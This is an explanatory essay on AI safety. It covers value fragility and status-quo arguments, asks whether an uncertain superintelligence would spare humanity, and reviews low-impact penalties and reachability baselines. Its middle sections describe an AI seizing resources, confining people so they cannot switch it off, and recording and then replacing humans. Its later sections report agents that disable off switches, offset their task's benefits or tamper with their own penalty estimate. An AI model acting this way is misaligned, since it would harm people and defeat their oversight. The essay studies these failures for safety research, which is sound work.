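A capable agent with a slightly wrong goal might make that sort of change. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in the 2009 post *Value is Fragile* that a future not shaped by detailed human values would contain almost nothing worthwhile. For example, a mind with nearly all human values but no dislike of repetition might work out the single best experience and replay it until the end of time. Yudkowsky thinks that losing this one value would ruin everything else, and that the same is true of several others.

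Cross and colleagues prove a version of this for a world with finitely many states, in which a person and an agent each rate every state from 0 to 1. If the person rates no state as perfect, the agent may need to disagree about only one state for the result to be as bad as possible. In their example, two trains approach a junction and an agent sets the points:

| What the trains do | Person's rating | Agent's rating |
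|---|---|---|
| Both go straight on | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only the second turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only the first turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The agent is right about three of the four states, but it aims for the state it rates highest, which is the crash. This failure is harder to produce when the person rates some states as perfect. If there are five such states and some others get different ratings, the agent would have to underrate all five and also overrate a very bad state before a crash became certain. Like the results on proxies, these show only that such an agent is possible.

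If value is fragile, an agent should be reluctant to rebuild the world around its own estimate of what is good. But in *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky concludes that people must keep steering the future rather than leave things alone, because in his view good things appear only when someone who values them acts to bring them about. The oxygen example suggests an exception, since people can come to value things that nobody set out to make. Still, the argument supports preserving people more strongly than most other existing things, because people hold the detailed information about what is valuable.

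### Chesterton's fence

The writer G. K. Chesterton gave a simpler reason to trust existing arrangements in his 1929 book *The Thing*. In the passage, which LessWrong reproduces, a reformer finds a fence across a road, sees no use for it and wants to clear it away. Chesterton advises refusing and telling the reformer to "go away and think". The reformer may be allowed to remove the fence after finding out what it is for.

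Fences take work to build, so a fence is evidence that someone had a reason to build it. The reformer's failure to see the reason is only weak evidence that there isn't one, especially if the reformer has just arrived. Suppose the woodland manager finds an old ditch along the bottom of a slope. It produces nothing, and filling it in would make room for more trees, but it may keep the village from flooding.

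Like lukstafi's argument, Chesterton's rule requires analysis before replacement, and it permits any change once the reformer understands the existing arrangement. But if the people who dug the ditch left no records, finding out its purpose may take more effort than the ditch could be worth, and a manager who applied the rule strictly could never fill it in.

People have been right to abolish or change many long-standing institutions and practices. Slavery and absolute monarchy lasted for centuries largely because they served the interests of powerful people. Britain's National Health Service worked reasonably well even though most predictions made about it at its founding were wrong, including the prediction that it would reduce total medical costs. Clean air laws and votes for women also went against long precedent.

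But most of these reformers knew why the arrangements they opposed existed. Britain extended the vote in stages between 1832 and 1928, after long debate at each stage, and it was obvious whom slavery benefited. So these cases are compatible with Chesterton's rule. They count more heavily against the stronger assumption that a lasting arrangement is probably good for everyone. RLSP relies on a version of this assumption when it treats the world as the work of one person, Alice. An agent that inferred human preferences from a slave plantation in the same way would mostly learn what the owner wanted.

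### The reversal test

People may also prefer existing things for no good reason. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) defines status quo bias as an inappropriate preference for an option because it preserves the status quo. In one study it describes, experimenters randomly gave each student a mug or a chocolate bar, then offered to swap it for the other. About 90% kept what they had, although random assignment should have left about half preferring the other gift.

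Bostrom and Ord accept that the students might have become fond of their mugs, which would not be a mistake. Fondness is harder to use as an explanation for another study, in which researchers asked Californian electricity customers to choose between six combinations of price and reliability. Among customers who already had a reliable supply, 60.2% chose to keep it, and 5.7% chose the cheaper, less reliable service that another group had. In that group, 58.3% preferred to keep the less reliable service, and 5.8% chose the reliable one.

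The reversal test is a way to detect status quo bias. Bostrom and Ord apply it to people who think that safely raising human intelligence would have bad consequences overall, by asking whether safely lowering it would be good. Most would say no. Holding both views implies that intelligence is already at or near the best possible level. This would be a surprising coincidence, so anyone who believes it needs to give a reason.

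Suppose the wood covers 40 hectares, and the manager opposes both felling 10 hectares and planting 10 more. Under the reversal test, the manager has to explain why 40 hectares should be the best size. Suppose the manager knows only that the best size is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 hectares, and that each hectare of error loses 1 unit of value. The average loss is then 26 units at the present size and 25 at 50 hectares, so the manager should plant the extra 10 hectares instead of opposing both changes.

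Suppose earlier villagers felled and planted until the size roughly suited them, so the best size is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 80 hectares. The average loss is 20 at the present size of 40 hectares, and 21.25 at either 30 or 50. The manager is right to oppose both changes, even though there is only a 2.5% chance that the best size is within one hectare of 40. An agent can prefer the status quo without believing it is best, provided it has no idea which direction of change would be an improvement. But it still needs a reason to centre its estimate on the present size. The manager has one if past villagers chose that size, but not if a lawsuit in 1740 fixed the boundary.

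People may have other reasons for opposing both changes. Felling and planting cost money, and a mistaken felling would take decades to put right. Bostrom and Ord agree that people can often meet the challenge, as a passage quoted in LessWrong's *Reversal test* shows. Clarke (2016) argues that they missed one way to meet it, and that the test is useful in fewer situations than they thought.

The test works best for a quantity that can go up or down, such as the size of a wood. It is harder to apply to clearing the wood, because clearing has no obvious opposite. A wood consists of thousands of interdependent species, and someone can consistently believe that most ways of rearranging them would make things worse, just as most rearrangements of a Minecraft city would.

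### Valuing what already exists

All of these arguments treat the existing world as evidence about value, so they lose their force once the agent has all the evidence it needs. In *Rescuing conservatism*, the philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011) defended a bias that does not rest on ignorance, towards keeping what is valuable even when something more valuable could replace it. *Finding Oneself in the Other*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of a collection that includes the essay, notes that this bias has limits.

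Cohen gives two main reasons for preserving existing things of value. Someone may value a thing as the particular thing it is, beyond the amount of value in it, or because of their special relation to it. Cohen also considers, more briefly, the idea that people should accept some things as given instead of shaping everything to their own aims.

Suppose the manager knows for certain that the present wood is worth 10 and that replacing it with a new wood would yield a net value of 11. The arguments from uncertainty then give no reason to keep the old wood. Cohen's view still gives one, though it might allow the replacement if the new wood were worth 50.

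One reply is that the comparison leaves out part of the old wood's value. People may value it partly because their grandparents walked there, and a new wood would not have that history. If the history is worth 3, the old wood is worth 13 and the manager should keep it simply because it is better. This reply explains many of the cases that make Cohen's view attractive, and it does not require any special bias towards existing things. If the new wood would be better even after counting the old wood's history, Cohen would still see some reason to keep the old one, while someone who cares only about total value would see none.

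An agent with Cohen's bias would remain somewhat conservative even after learning everything it could, unlike an agent that is cautious only because it is uncertain. But the bias protects only valuable things, so the agent would still have to find out which things are valuable. If it could not tell whether lichens had any value, the bias would give it no reason to spare them.

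## Whether a superintelligence with such values would spare humanity

The boldest use of the argument for caution concerns a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. If such an AI did not know what was valuable, it might keep people alive in case they were valuable, even if nobody had designed it to care about them.

### Three routes to benevolence

Fox and Shulman considered three ways in which intelligence might lead an AI to treat people well. It might find that treating people well serves its own goals, it might have a lasting disposition to be kind, or it might value human welfare for its own sake. They argued that each of these is either insufficient or unlikely in a highly intelligent AI unless its designers deliberately arrange otherwise.

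In the talk that Cannon summarised, Fox used people's treatment of horses to show the limits of kindness that must benefit whoever shows it. Cannon objected that the animal rights movement is gaining influence. Fox also argued that people can survive in only a narrow range of the possible arrangements of the universe's atoms, so achieving most complex goals would rule out human survival. Cannon replied that an AI with several competing goals might adjust them towards benevolence over time, as people sometimes do.

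More recently, Dung argued in *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?* that a superintelligence with final goals that are bad for humanity would usually keep them, even if it were very good at moral judgement. Knowing that an act is wrong need not give the AI any motive to avoid it.

The reply from lukstafi in effect adds a fourth route: an AI might spare people because they could be part of the value it is looking for. This route requires the AI to think that it might value people, whether or not it already does. In the discussion that followed, lukstafi did not deny that an AI might commit atrocities, but argued that there was more room for benevolence than Fox and Shulman had recognised.

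### Goals that are cheap to evaluate

Many possible goals leave no such doubt. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) gives the examples of counting the grains of sand on an island, calculating the digits of pi and maximising the number of paperclips. He argues that an AI with a goal like these would be easier to create than one with humanlike values. An AI maximising paperclips can count them, and it has no reason to suspect that people are among the things it should maximise.

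The best reply is that developers train today's AI systems instead of writing their goals by hand, so the goals may be complicated and unclear even to the AI. But a complicated goal may still contain a simple part that rewards taking everything. *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (Yudkowsky, 2024) suggests that training might produce a goal with a hundred pieces, and that the AI could probably always satisfy at least one of them slightly better by using more energy. The AI could be unsure about the other ninety-nine and still have a definite reason to use the Earth.

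An AI with a simple goal can still be uncertain whether it has achieved that goal, but this uncertainty does not protect people. Bostrom describes an AI whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could keep testing whether there are 32 and whether each meets the specification. Each test is worth less than the last, but if nothing else would serve its goal better, the AI will keep acquiring resources for more tests.

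An AI might also discard a value because evaluating it is costly. Bostrom points out that an agent has a reason to drop part of its goals if storing or processing that part takes a lot of resources relative to the chance that it will ever matter. Suppose the woodland manager cares about lichens and so needs a yearly survey that costs 2 and has a 1% chance of improving a decision by 50. The average gain is 0.5 a year, less than the survey costs, so the manager would do better to stop thinking about lichens.

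Bostrom notes that agents also have a strong reason to protect their final goals, because an agent is more likely to achieve a goal if it keeps that goal. An AI would therefore drop only the parts of its goals that rarely affect its decisions. Concern for people could be one of those parts if the AI expected to spread across billions of star systems and find people in only one.

### Recording people and replacing them

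A commenter told lukstafi that an AI might record people and then replace them. The commenter suggested that replacement would even have an advantage, because living people keep using up order and energy that the AI can never recover.

lukstafi replied that if the AI scans people, computes some statistics and throws the rest away, it has killed them. If it keeps all the information, it has done something more like freezing them, because it could in principle bring them back. So the argument from uncertainty rules out scanning people and discarding the information, but may allow scanning them and keeping all of it.

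Whether the AI should record people and then replace them depends on how much of their value the record would lose. Suppose the AI thinks there is a 1% chance that people are worth 1,000 units, for an expected value of 10, and it would gain 1 unit by using the Earth's matter now instead of after it has finished evaluating them. If recording is free and preserves 99% of people's value, then recording and replacing them is worth $1 + 9.9 = 10.9$, and the AI should do it. If the record preserves only 80%, the total is 9, and the AI should leave people alone. The two options are equal at 90%.

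A record of humanity might miss a lot if the value lies in people's lives continuing or in what they would go on to do. A seed bank, for example, preserves a forest's genes but not its soil or future growth. However, a superintelligence might be able to simulate people from the record and watch what they do. It would then have little need for the originals, and its uncertainty about what is valuable would protect them only if it thought that being the original might matter.

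### Computing power and control

An agent whose values take a lot of computation to evaluate has a reason to want more computers. Bostrom argues that intelligence and resources are useful for almost any final goal, so agents with very different goals will tend to seek both. Even a superintelligence that cared only about its home planet could use material from the rest of the universe to build computers that calculate better ways of running the planet.

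The woodland manager can face the same pressure. In the original figures, clearing the wood was worth 25, keeping it without a survey was worth 19, and a free and conclusive survey would have raised the expected result to 32.5. Suppose the survey costs 3 and the manager has no money, but can raise 3 by felling a fifth of the wood. If value is proportional to area, the felled part is worth $25/5 - 3 = 2$ after paying for the survey, and the rest is worth $0.8 \times 32.5 = 26$. The total of 28 is higher than for either other option, so the manager should fell a fifth of the wood to find out whether the rest is worth keeping.

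Whether the AI's need for resources to evaluate its values threatens people depends on where it can get them. If computers made from asteroids are nearly as good as computers made from the Earth, the AI can evaluate people without harming them. If it has to start with the Earth's resources, it may use up part of what it is trying to evaluate.

An AI might decide that so much evaluation isn't worth the trouble and leave things as they are. Yudkowsky argues that this laziness is unstable, because the easiest course for a lazy AI may be to build another AI that isn't lazy and let it do the work. Developers would also replace a lazy AI. If a company's AI escaped into the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would count it as a failure and build another.

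The AI would also have a reason to control people. They might switch it off before it finished its evaluation, and having built one superintelligence, they might build a rival. An AI that wanted to preserve people as evidence could prevent both by confining them. It would have a reason to leave them free only if it thought that their freedom was part of their value, or that it could learn more from them if they were free.

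### The price of Earth's sunlight

An AI that is completely indifferent to people would have a reason to use the Earth as long as the planet's matter and energy were worth more to it than the resources needed to extract them. The abundance of material elsewhere in the universe wouldn't remove this reason, because the AI could use both. It could also kill everyone without touching the Earth. If it surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, a structure called a Dyson sphere, the Earth would freeze.

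Yudkowsky calculates that an AI leaving a gap for the Earth in a Dyson sphere would lose about 0.000000045% of the Sun's energy, because the Earth covers that fraction of the sky as seen from the Sun. For Bernard Arnault, whose fortune Yudkowsky puts at $170 billion, the equivalent would be $77. Yudkowsky argues that Arnault's wealth does not lead him to give $77 to whoever asks. Arnault could easily spend that much, but whether he does depends almost entirely on whether he wants what it would buy.

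A superintelligence could probably produce more with the Earth's sunlight than people could offer for it in trade. By the law of comparative advantage, two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything, but Yudkowsky argues that the law assumes both parties will go on existing. For example, horses could still do useful work after the invention of the car, but often not enough to pay for their hay.

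All this applies to an AI that is certain people are worth nothing to it. An AI that is unsure may reach the opposite conclusion, because it would give up so little by sparing them. If it sees a one-in-a-million chance that living people are worth a thousandth as much as everything else it could do with the Sun's energy, their expected value is a billionth of that total. This is about twice what the AI would lose by letting them keep their sunlight, so it should leave the gap. This is the strongest argument for lukstafi's claim, since the AI needs only a very slight suspicion that people matter.

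The first of three difficulties with this argument is that people are not the only things that might matter. If each exception took as much sunlight as sparing humanity, the AI could make only about 2.2 billion before it ran out, and it can imagine far more things that might have value. People would therefore need a stronger claim than most. They may have one because they are unusually complex and hard to replace, which is why lukstafi singled out complex systems.

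Another difficulty is that a recording of humanity would take even fewer resources than leaving people their sunlight. The AI should use the extra resources to keep people alive only if it suspects that a recording would leave out enough of their value to justify it.

A superintelligence may also have to give up much more at first to spare humanity. It would begin on Earth, and working around eight billion people might slow it down. In a future of a billion years, it would lose about twice as much from even one year's delay as from giving up the sunlight.

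### Whether a little concern would be enough

Some people expect an AI to spare humanity because it would care slightly about people, not because it would be uncertain. People spend a small part of their wealth preserving endangered species and historic objects. Jeff Bezos, for example, paid to recover Apollo rocket engines from the bottom of the Atlantic. A similar share of AI systems' resources would be more than enough to keep everyone alive. A human body uses about 100 watts, so eight billion people use about 800 gigawatts, a tiny fraction of the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

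AI systems might acquire such concern from the human writing in their training data. They might also learn a general respect for other beings' boundaries. An AI with this attitude would never make a special effort to create people, but it would leave existing people alone. Cohen's bias towards existing things of value would have a similar effect.

However, an AI can predict what a caring person would write without caring itself. Humans' own record is also discouraging, since they have driven many species to extinction and often taken land from weaker peoples. An AI that cared slightly about people might also care about the wrong thing. It might be satisfied with storing scans of their brains, or with beings that resembled people only in the respects it happened to value. Slight concern would be enough only if the AI cared about people living lives they would want.

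Even if a superintelligence spared humanity, people might never regain control of the future. In this outcome, which some writers call permanent disempowerment, humanity would keep a small share of the universe's resources and perhaps live well on it, but could never obtain more. Survival is plausible because sparing people would take only a tiny share of the AI's resources. This also helps explain why people might get so little, since an AI that would give up a billionth of its resources for them might refuse to give up a tenth.

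An uncertain AI has one reason to be more generous. If it thinks people might discover something valuable that it would miss, it should let them keep growing, experimenting and changing their minds. But it would still have to weigh this against every other use of the resources, and it might decide that a small free community was enough.

### Goals that are hard to compute on purpose

Some researchers have deliberately proposed goals that an AI could not work out directly. In *Formalizing value extrapolation* (Christiano, 2012), for example, the designer starts with a mathematical model of a particular person's brain. The designer then specifies a hypothetical environment where this person has an unlimited computer and can think, consult simulated colleagues and take as long as they need. The AI's utility function $U$ is whatever the person finally decides on.

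*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* compares this to defining $n$ as the number of primes below $2^{2^{100}}$. The definition is precise, but nobody can calculate $n$, so an AI would have to act on its best guess about $U$.

Christiano argued that a superintelligence could have well-founded beliefs about its values, $U$, before it knew exactly what $U$ was. If it could reason as well as people can, it would avoid anything that people suspect is bad according to $U$, such as torture. It would also avoid killing everyone, because a person who thought about the matter for a very long time would probably object.

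Commenters were less confident, because the AI might need an enormous amount of computing to predict the hypothetical person's decision, and "eat the universe" to get it. One commenter proposed the name "eventually-Friendly AI" for a system whose goal is correct but remains unclear to it for a long time. Such a system might begin by seizing resources, which are useful whatever the goal turns out to be, and destroy things it would later realise it valued. It would keep doing this indefinitely if it never worked out its goal.

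Another commenter replied that an AI clever enough to see why it should take over the world would probably also see why it should do so without destroying anything. This commenter was more worried that the AI wouldn't manage to do anything at all.

The disagreement is about whether the AI would understand enough about $U$ before it had the power to do serious damage. Suppose using the Earth for computing would gain it 1 unit, but would lose 1,000 units if $U$ values the people there. The AI should leave the Earth alone if it thinks the chance that $U$ values them is more than one in a thousand. An AI that knew $U$ came from a human mind would surely put the chance far higher.

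But the AI might not be able to use that fact. In the same discussion, a commenter imagined replacing the brain data in the definition with a cryptographic hash, a short code from which nobody can feasibly recover the original data. The definition would instruct the AI to search for the data that matched the hash. It would still specify the same $U$, and people could still say that $U$ probably condemned torture. The AI could not infer this from the definition, because the hash would look like a random string to it.

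Real brain data would be easier to interpret than a hash, though perhaps still too hard for an early AI. The AI might instead use people's understanding of one another, or ask them. It would have to realise that the people around it are relevant to the formula it is trying to maximise. A designer could make this easier by defining the goal in terms of people in the world the AI affects, instead of a hypothetical person with an infinite computer.

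Christiano claimed only that the goal was "not terrible", meaning that pursuing it without restrictions would not obviously lead to terrible results. He also wrote that nobody would want to run an AI with the values he described.

### Leake's QACI

Leake, in *an Evangelion dialogue explaining the QACI alignment plan*, develops a related proposal. QACI stands for "question-answer counterfactual interval", and it works roughly as follows:

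1. Before the AI starts, a computer generates a large random file, the question, and a user reads it.
2. The user has about a week to produce another file, the answer.
3. The AI considers what the user would have answered if the question had been different, for instance if it had asked for a good way to score actions.
4. The imagined user can pass notes to further imagined versions of the same week, until one of them returns a finished scoring function.
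5. The AI returns a single action and halts.

The AI doesn't know which of many hypotheses $h$ describes the world containing the user, so it chooses the action $a$ with the highest average score:

$$\text{score}(a) = \sum_h p(h)\,u_h(a).$$

Here $p(h)$ is the weight of each hypothesis $h$, and $u_h$ is the scoring function that the user would eventually return if $h$ were true. Leake and Persson set out the mathematics in full in *formalizing the QACI alignment formal-goal*. The exact calculation would involve simulating whole universes, so the AI has to guess. Leake expects a capable AI to guess well, and notes that it could ask people for help.

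Leake does not expect uncertainty about the answer to make the AI gentle. The AI's task is to solve a mathematical problem, which does not require it to care about the world it runs in. According to Leake, it would take over the world and kill everyone if it could, to get as much computing power as possible. The plan therefore requires strong confinement, so that the AI can affect the world only through the action it returns.

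Unlike the AI in lukstafi's argument, this one isn't looking for value in its surroundings. A formula fixes the correct answer, which stays the same whatever happens to the people outside. Killing them would cost the AI some useful advisers, but it would not lower the score of any action. **Costly evaluation gives an AI a reason to spare people only if it thinks that the value it is looking for might be in them.**

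Even perfect confinement would only postpone the question of whether people survive. Leake expects the AI's single action to be building and launching a better AI, which would then act in the world without the first one's restrictions. People's survival would depend on how well the first AI had guessed what the user would want.

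## Penalising change: baselines and reachability

An AI that is sure of its goal has no reason of its own to be careful with things outside that goal. Some researchers have therefore tried to make agents cautious with an impact measure, which penalises change. The agent then makes a large change only if the task reward outweighs the penalty. It doesn't have to judge whether the change is good or bad, so the method might work even when that judgement is very hard to make.

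Most impact measures give the agent a total reward of the form

$$r(s_t,a_t) - \beta\, d(s_{t+1}; s'_{t+1}).$$

Here $r$ is the task reward, $s'$ is the baseline (the state or course of events from which change is measured), $d$ is the distance between the actual state and the baseline, and $\beta$ is the penalty weight.

When the woodland manager's estimates had a noise of 3 and the average change was worth −1, a plan needed an estimate above 9 to beat keeping the wood. A manager that subtracted 9 from every plan's estimate would make the same choices without knowing its prior or its noise, but the designer would have to pick the right penalty. If the average change were worth 0, the right penalty would be 0, and subtracting 9 would make the manager reject good plans.

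### A world without the AI

Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, proposed an early version for very powerful AI systems. They hoped that an AI with a dangerous goal, such as making paperclips, would make a few more paperclips and otherwise leave the world alone. Its utility would be

$$U = u - \mu R,$$

where $u$ measures success at the task, $R$ is the penalty and $\mu$ is its weight. The designer caps $u$ at a level the AI can nearly reach without much trouble, but puts no cap on $R$. Otherwise the AI might accept an enormous penalty in exchange for an enormous number of paperclips.

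The baseline is the world in which nobody succeeds in switching the AI on. To make this a real possibility, the signal that starts the AI could pass through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it. Let $X$ be the event that the signal gets through. The AI has low impact if the likely future given $X$ resembles the likely future given $\neg X$. The AI would also run in a sealed box, so that people outside could not tell whether it was on and would not react to its mere existence.

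Penalising change is difficult because everything an AI does changes something. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI that makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. Because the AI serves apricots instead of biscuits, the voter chooses Alice over Bob, and Alice wins by that vote. They don't want to count this as high impact, because any number of small events could have swung the election and nobody could have predicted which way. So they look for differences that someone could predict.

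One of their definitions describes the world by millions or billions of varied facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the South Pole at night and the closing prices on the Shanghai stock exchange. If $V_w$ is the list of values these variables take in world $w$, the penalty is

$$R = \max_w |P(V_w|X) - P(V_w|\neg X)|.$$

The AI estimates the probabilities itself, so nobody has to measure the variables. An AI trying to take over the world would probably disturb many of the variables along the way. Once in control, it could set them to whatever values it liked, so the penalty has to stop it before then.

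Armstrong and Levinstein also suggest taking a large set of utility functions, including many that people might hold, and penalising the largest difference that $X$ makes to the expected value of any of them. Another idea is to penalise detectability. If nobody can tell from the surviving evidence whether a certain person lived in nineteenth-century London, that person probably had little effect. Similarly, an AI has had little effect if a very good reasoner, studying the world fifty years later, would need a lot of data to tell whether anyone had switched it on.

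They also consider comparing the overall shapes of the two probability distributions, because a powerful AI would concentrate probability on the futures it wanted. But an AI might produce a distribution of the right shape around a completely different world.

### Getting useful work from a low-impact AI

The obvious way to get useful work out of such an AI is to start with $\mu$ so large that it does nothing, then lower $\mu$ until it does something helpful. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that the AI might stay inactive through a million small reductions and then become dangerous at the next one. There may be no value of $\mu$ that makes the AI both useful and safe. News that the AI had done anything could affect economic policy and later AI research, so its only options might be to do nothing or to have a large impact.

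In *RLVP* (2026), agents trained at the cautious extreme, with a penalty and no reward for the task, finished with a success rate of zero in every run, although the penalty was for breaking rules rather than for changing the world. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces the fixed penalty weight with one that the system adjusts as it runs, with a formal guarantee on how often violations occur.

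Armstrong and Levinstein prefer to exempt the effect the designer wants from the penalty. The simplest version exempts the content of the AI's messages. The AI then has no incentive to influence the world by other routes, but the messages can still be dangerous.

They therefore suggest exempting a result from the penalty instead. Suppose the AI recommends one of a thousand stocks, and if the AI is off, a random process recommends one. A year later, the owners announce whether the recommended stock beat all the others. The AI compares its world only with worlds in which the random process also picked the winner. It can therefore raise the chance of recommending the winner from one in a thousand to something much higher without penalty, but it is penalised for any further difference it makes.

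In one example, an asteroid is heading for the Earth, and two AIs, Alice and Bob, have to aim a laser at it. Alice works out the horizontal coordinate and measures her impact only in worlds where Bob is off. The laser misses in those worlds anyway, so giving the right coordinate has little impact. Bob reasons in the same way about the vertical coordinate. Both are in fact on, and the laser deflects the asteroid. The scheme fails if each AI can see that the other is running, because each would then have to act on an assumption it knew was false.

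Another weakness of the proposal is that the AI calculates its own penalty, so it might alter the part of itself that makes the estimate. Many AIs could also have a large combined impact even if each has a small one. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest making each AI indifferent to the others, but they call this a patch. They point out that people stop patching when they can no longer think of problems, which may happen before the design is safe.

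### Three baselines

A penalty can also use a baseline closer to the agent's current situation. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) compares three baselines in small grid worlds, two of which contain a conveyor belt.

The simplest baseline is the starting state, the world as it is when the agent begins work. In the Sushi test, a belt carries a dish towards a hungry person, who eats it if it reaches the end. The agent must reach a goal square, which takes the same number of steps whether or not it touches the dish. Once the person eats the sushi, some states that were reachable at the start no longer are, so the agent may take the dish off the belt to avoid a penalty. This is interference, which means stopping changes that others cause. The agent that broke a toy train because a moving train differs from a stationary one made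 the same kind of mistake. A woodland manager with this baseline might prop up every dying oak and shoot all the deer to keep the wood as it was.

The inaction baseline is the course of events had the agent never acted. It removes the incentive to interfere, because the person would have eaten the sushi anyway. But it fails in the Vase test, where the belt carries a vase that will fall off the end and break. The agent gets a reward for taking the vase off the belt. The vase would have broken without the agent, so the agent keeps incurring a penalty while the vase is intact. It can end the penalty by putting the vase back on the belt and letting it break. Krakovna and colleagues call this offsetting, which here means undoing the task's benefit to return to the baseline. Similarly, a manager hired to cure diseased ash trees might cure them, collect the reward and then fell them, because they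 would have died without the cure.

The stepwise inaction baseline compares each action with a single no-op at that moment. Taking the vase off the belt incurs one penalty, in the same step as the reward. From the next step on, the baseline assumes the vase stays where it is, so the agent gains nothing by putting it back.

This baseline can miss delayed effects. If an agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact a moment later, and by the time it breaks, the baseline already includes the break. The usual remedy is an inaction rollout. The designer simulates one future in which the agent acts and then does nothing more, and another in which it does nothing from the start, and compares the two. The vase breaks only in the first, so the penalty applies when the agent puts the vase on the belt.

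This baseline also works badly when a no-op would do harm, such as letting a car crash on a winding road. The agent is then not penalised for any harm that the crash would have caused anyway, so it can spill coffee all over the car. Following the road would be a better default, but such a default is hard to define for every task. Marklund and colleagues define baseline value without choosing a no-op. Their model has a separate rule for how the world changes when nobody deploys the agent, but someone applying the definition would still have to work out that rule.

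### Relative reachability

The designer also has to choose the distance. The reachability of state $y$ from state $x$ is

$$R(x;y) = \max_\pi E\big[\gamma_r^{N_\pi(x;y)}\big],$$

where $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps that policy $\pi$ takes to get from $x$ to $y$. If the discount factor $\gamma_r$ is 1, reachability is simply the chance of ever getting there. If it is below 1, distant states count as less reachable.

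An obvious distance is unreachability, $1 - R(s_t;s'_t)$, which measures how hard it is to get back to the baseline. In a deterministic environment without discounting, it is 1 after any irreversible action, whether the agent has broken one vase or a hundred. If the agent's task requires one irreversible action, the penalty therefore gives it no reason to avoid others. For example, a robot that has to break eggs for an omelette would receive no extra penalty for setting fire to the kitchen.

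Relative reachability instead counts how many states the agent has put out of reach:

$$d_{RR}(s_t;s'_t) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} \max\big(R(s'_t;s) - R(s_t;s),\, 0\big).$$

For every state $s$, this subtracts the current reachability of $s$ from its reachability under the baseline, counts any gain as zero, and averages the results over all $|S|$ states.

Suppose a robot can be on the left or right of a room and a vase can be intact or broken, which gives four states. Under the baseline, the vase is intact and the robot can reach all four. If it breaks the vase, it loses two of them:

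| State | Reachability under the baseline | Reachability after breaking the vase | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, intact | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Right, intact | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Left, broken | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Right, broken | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The average loss is 0.5. With $\beta = 10$, the robot receives a penalty of 5 for breaking the vase, so it will walk around the vase unless doing so reduces its reward by more than 5. Without discounting, walking across the room carries no penalty, because the robot can walk back. With a discount factor of 0.9 and one step for either crossing the room or breaking the vase, breaking the vase from the left gives an average loss of 0.475, and walking to the right gives about 0.05. Discounting therefore adds a small penalty for reversible changes.

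With a hundred vases, breaking one still puts half of all states out of reach, and breaking a second puts half of the remaining states out of reach. The penalty is 0.5 for the first vase, 0.25 for the second and only about 0.001 for the tenth. Relative reachability therefore penalises breaking a hundred vases more than breaking one, but a robot that has already broken nine has very little reason to spare the rest. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight than others, which could reduce this problem if the designer knew which states to favour.

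### What each choice got wrong

Krakovna and colleagues trained agents with every combination of baseline and distance, tuning $\beta$ separately for each combination and test. Their third test, Box, has a box in the agent's way. The shorter route pushes it into a corner, where it stays for good. The slightly longer route pushes it to one side, where the agent can still move it, although the world can no longer return exactly to its starting state. These are the results with discounting, where relative reachability penalises only losses:

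| Test | Distance | Starting state | Never acted | Single no-op |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi | Unreachability | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Sushi | Relative reachability | Interferes | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Vase | Unreachability | Succeeds | Offsets | Succeeds |
| Vase | Relative reachability | Succeeds | Offsets | Succeeds |
| Box | Unreachability | Traps the box | Traps the box | Traps the box |
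| Box | Relative reachability | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |

The unreachability penalty passed the Sushi test with the starting state as its baseline only because the moving belt made that state unreachable whatever the agent did. The penalty was therefore always at its maximum and did not affect the agent's choices.

Without discounting, relative reachability also avoided offsetting under the never-acted baseline. Taking the vase off the belt is reversible, so the agent received no penalty for it and had nothing to gain by undoing it. Attainable utility, a distance that compares how well the agent could pursue other goals, did about as well as relative reachability.

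The post *designing agent incentives to avoid side effects* concludes that the baseline causes interference and offsetting, though a suitable distance can reduce them. It attributes trapping the box to the distance and concludes that no baseline can prevent it. A separate team studying attainable utility made a similar comparison and got mostly the same results.

In a further test, the agent could disable its off switch. With the never-acted baseline, agents penalised only for losses of reachability disabled the switch, while agents also penalised for gains did not. This would be expected if staying on lets the agent reach more states. But penalising gains also discourages useful changes, such as clearing a blocked path.

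Exact relative reachability does not scale beyond toy worlds like these, because it needs the reachability between every pair of states, and a room with just a hundred vases has more than $10^{30}$ states. The distance also depends on what the agent can do. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023), a review of the field, points out that a powerful enough agent can make drastic changes and still keep its own options. If a manager could regrow an ancient wood at any time, the penalty for clearing it would be very small, even if the manager never intended to regrow it.

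### Rewarding possible future tasks

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) argue in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* that an agent should keep states within reach because people may want it to do something else later. A robot that breaks a vase today can't put flowers in it tomorrow. Their method therefore gives the agent an extra reward for being able to carry out possible future tasks. Each task is to reach some goal state, and every state is equally likely to be the goal. If the agent needs $n$ steps to reach the goal, its ability to do the task is worth $\gamma^n$.

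On its own, this reward leads to interference. If a person is about to eat some food, future tasks involving that food will become impossible, so the agent has a reason to take it away. Krakovna and colleagues define an agent as having an incentive to interfere if, without the reward for the current task, it could earn more by departing from the default than by following it.

To remove this incentive, the method imagines a second agent that has followed the default from the start. Both agents then try the future task, and the real agent earns its reward only when both have reached the goal. If the real agent needs 2 steps and the imaginary one needs 5, the task is worth $\gamma^5$. If the imaginary agent can never reach the goal, the task is worth nothing, so the real agent gains nothing by saving the food. Krakovna and colleagues prove that in a world without chance, following the default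 earns the highest possible extra reward. In such worlds, the method also creates the same incentives as relative reachability.

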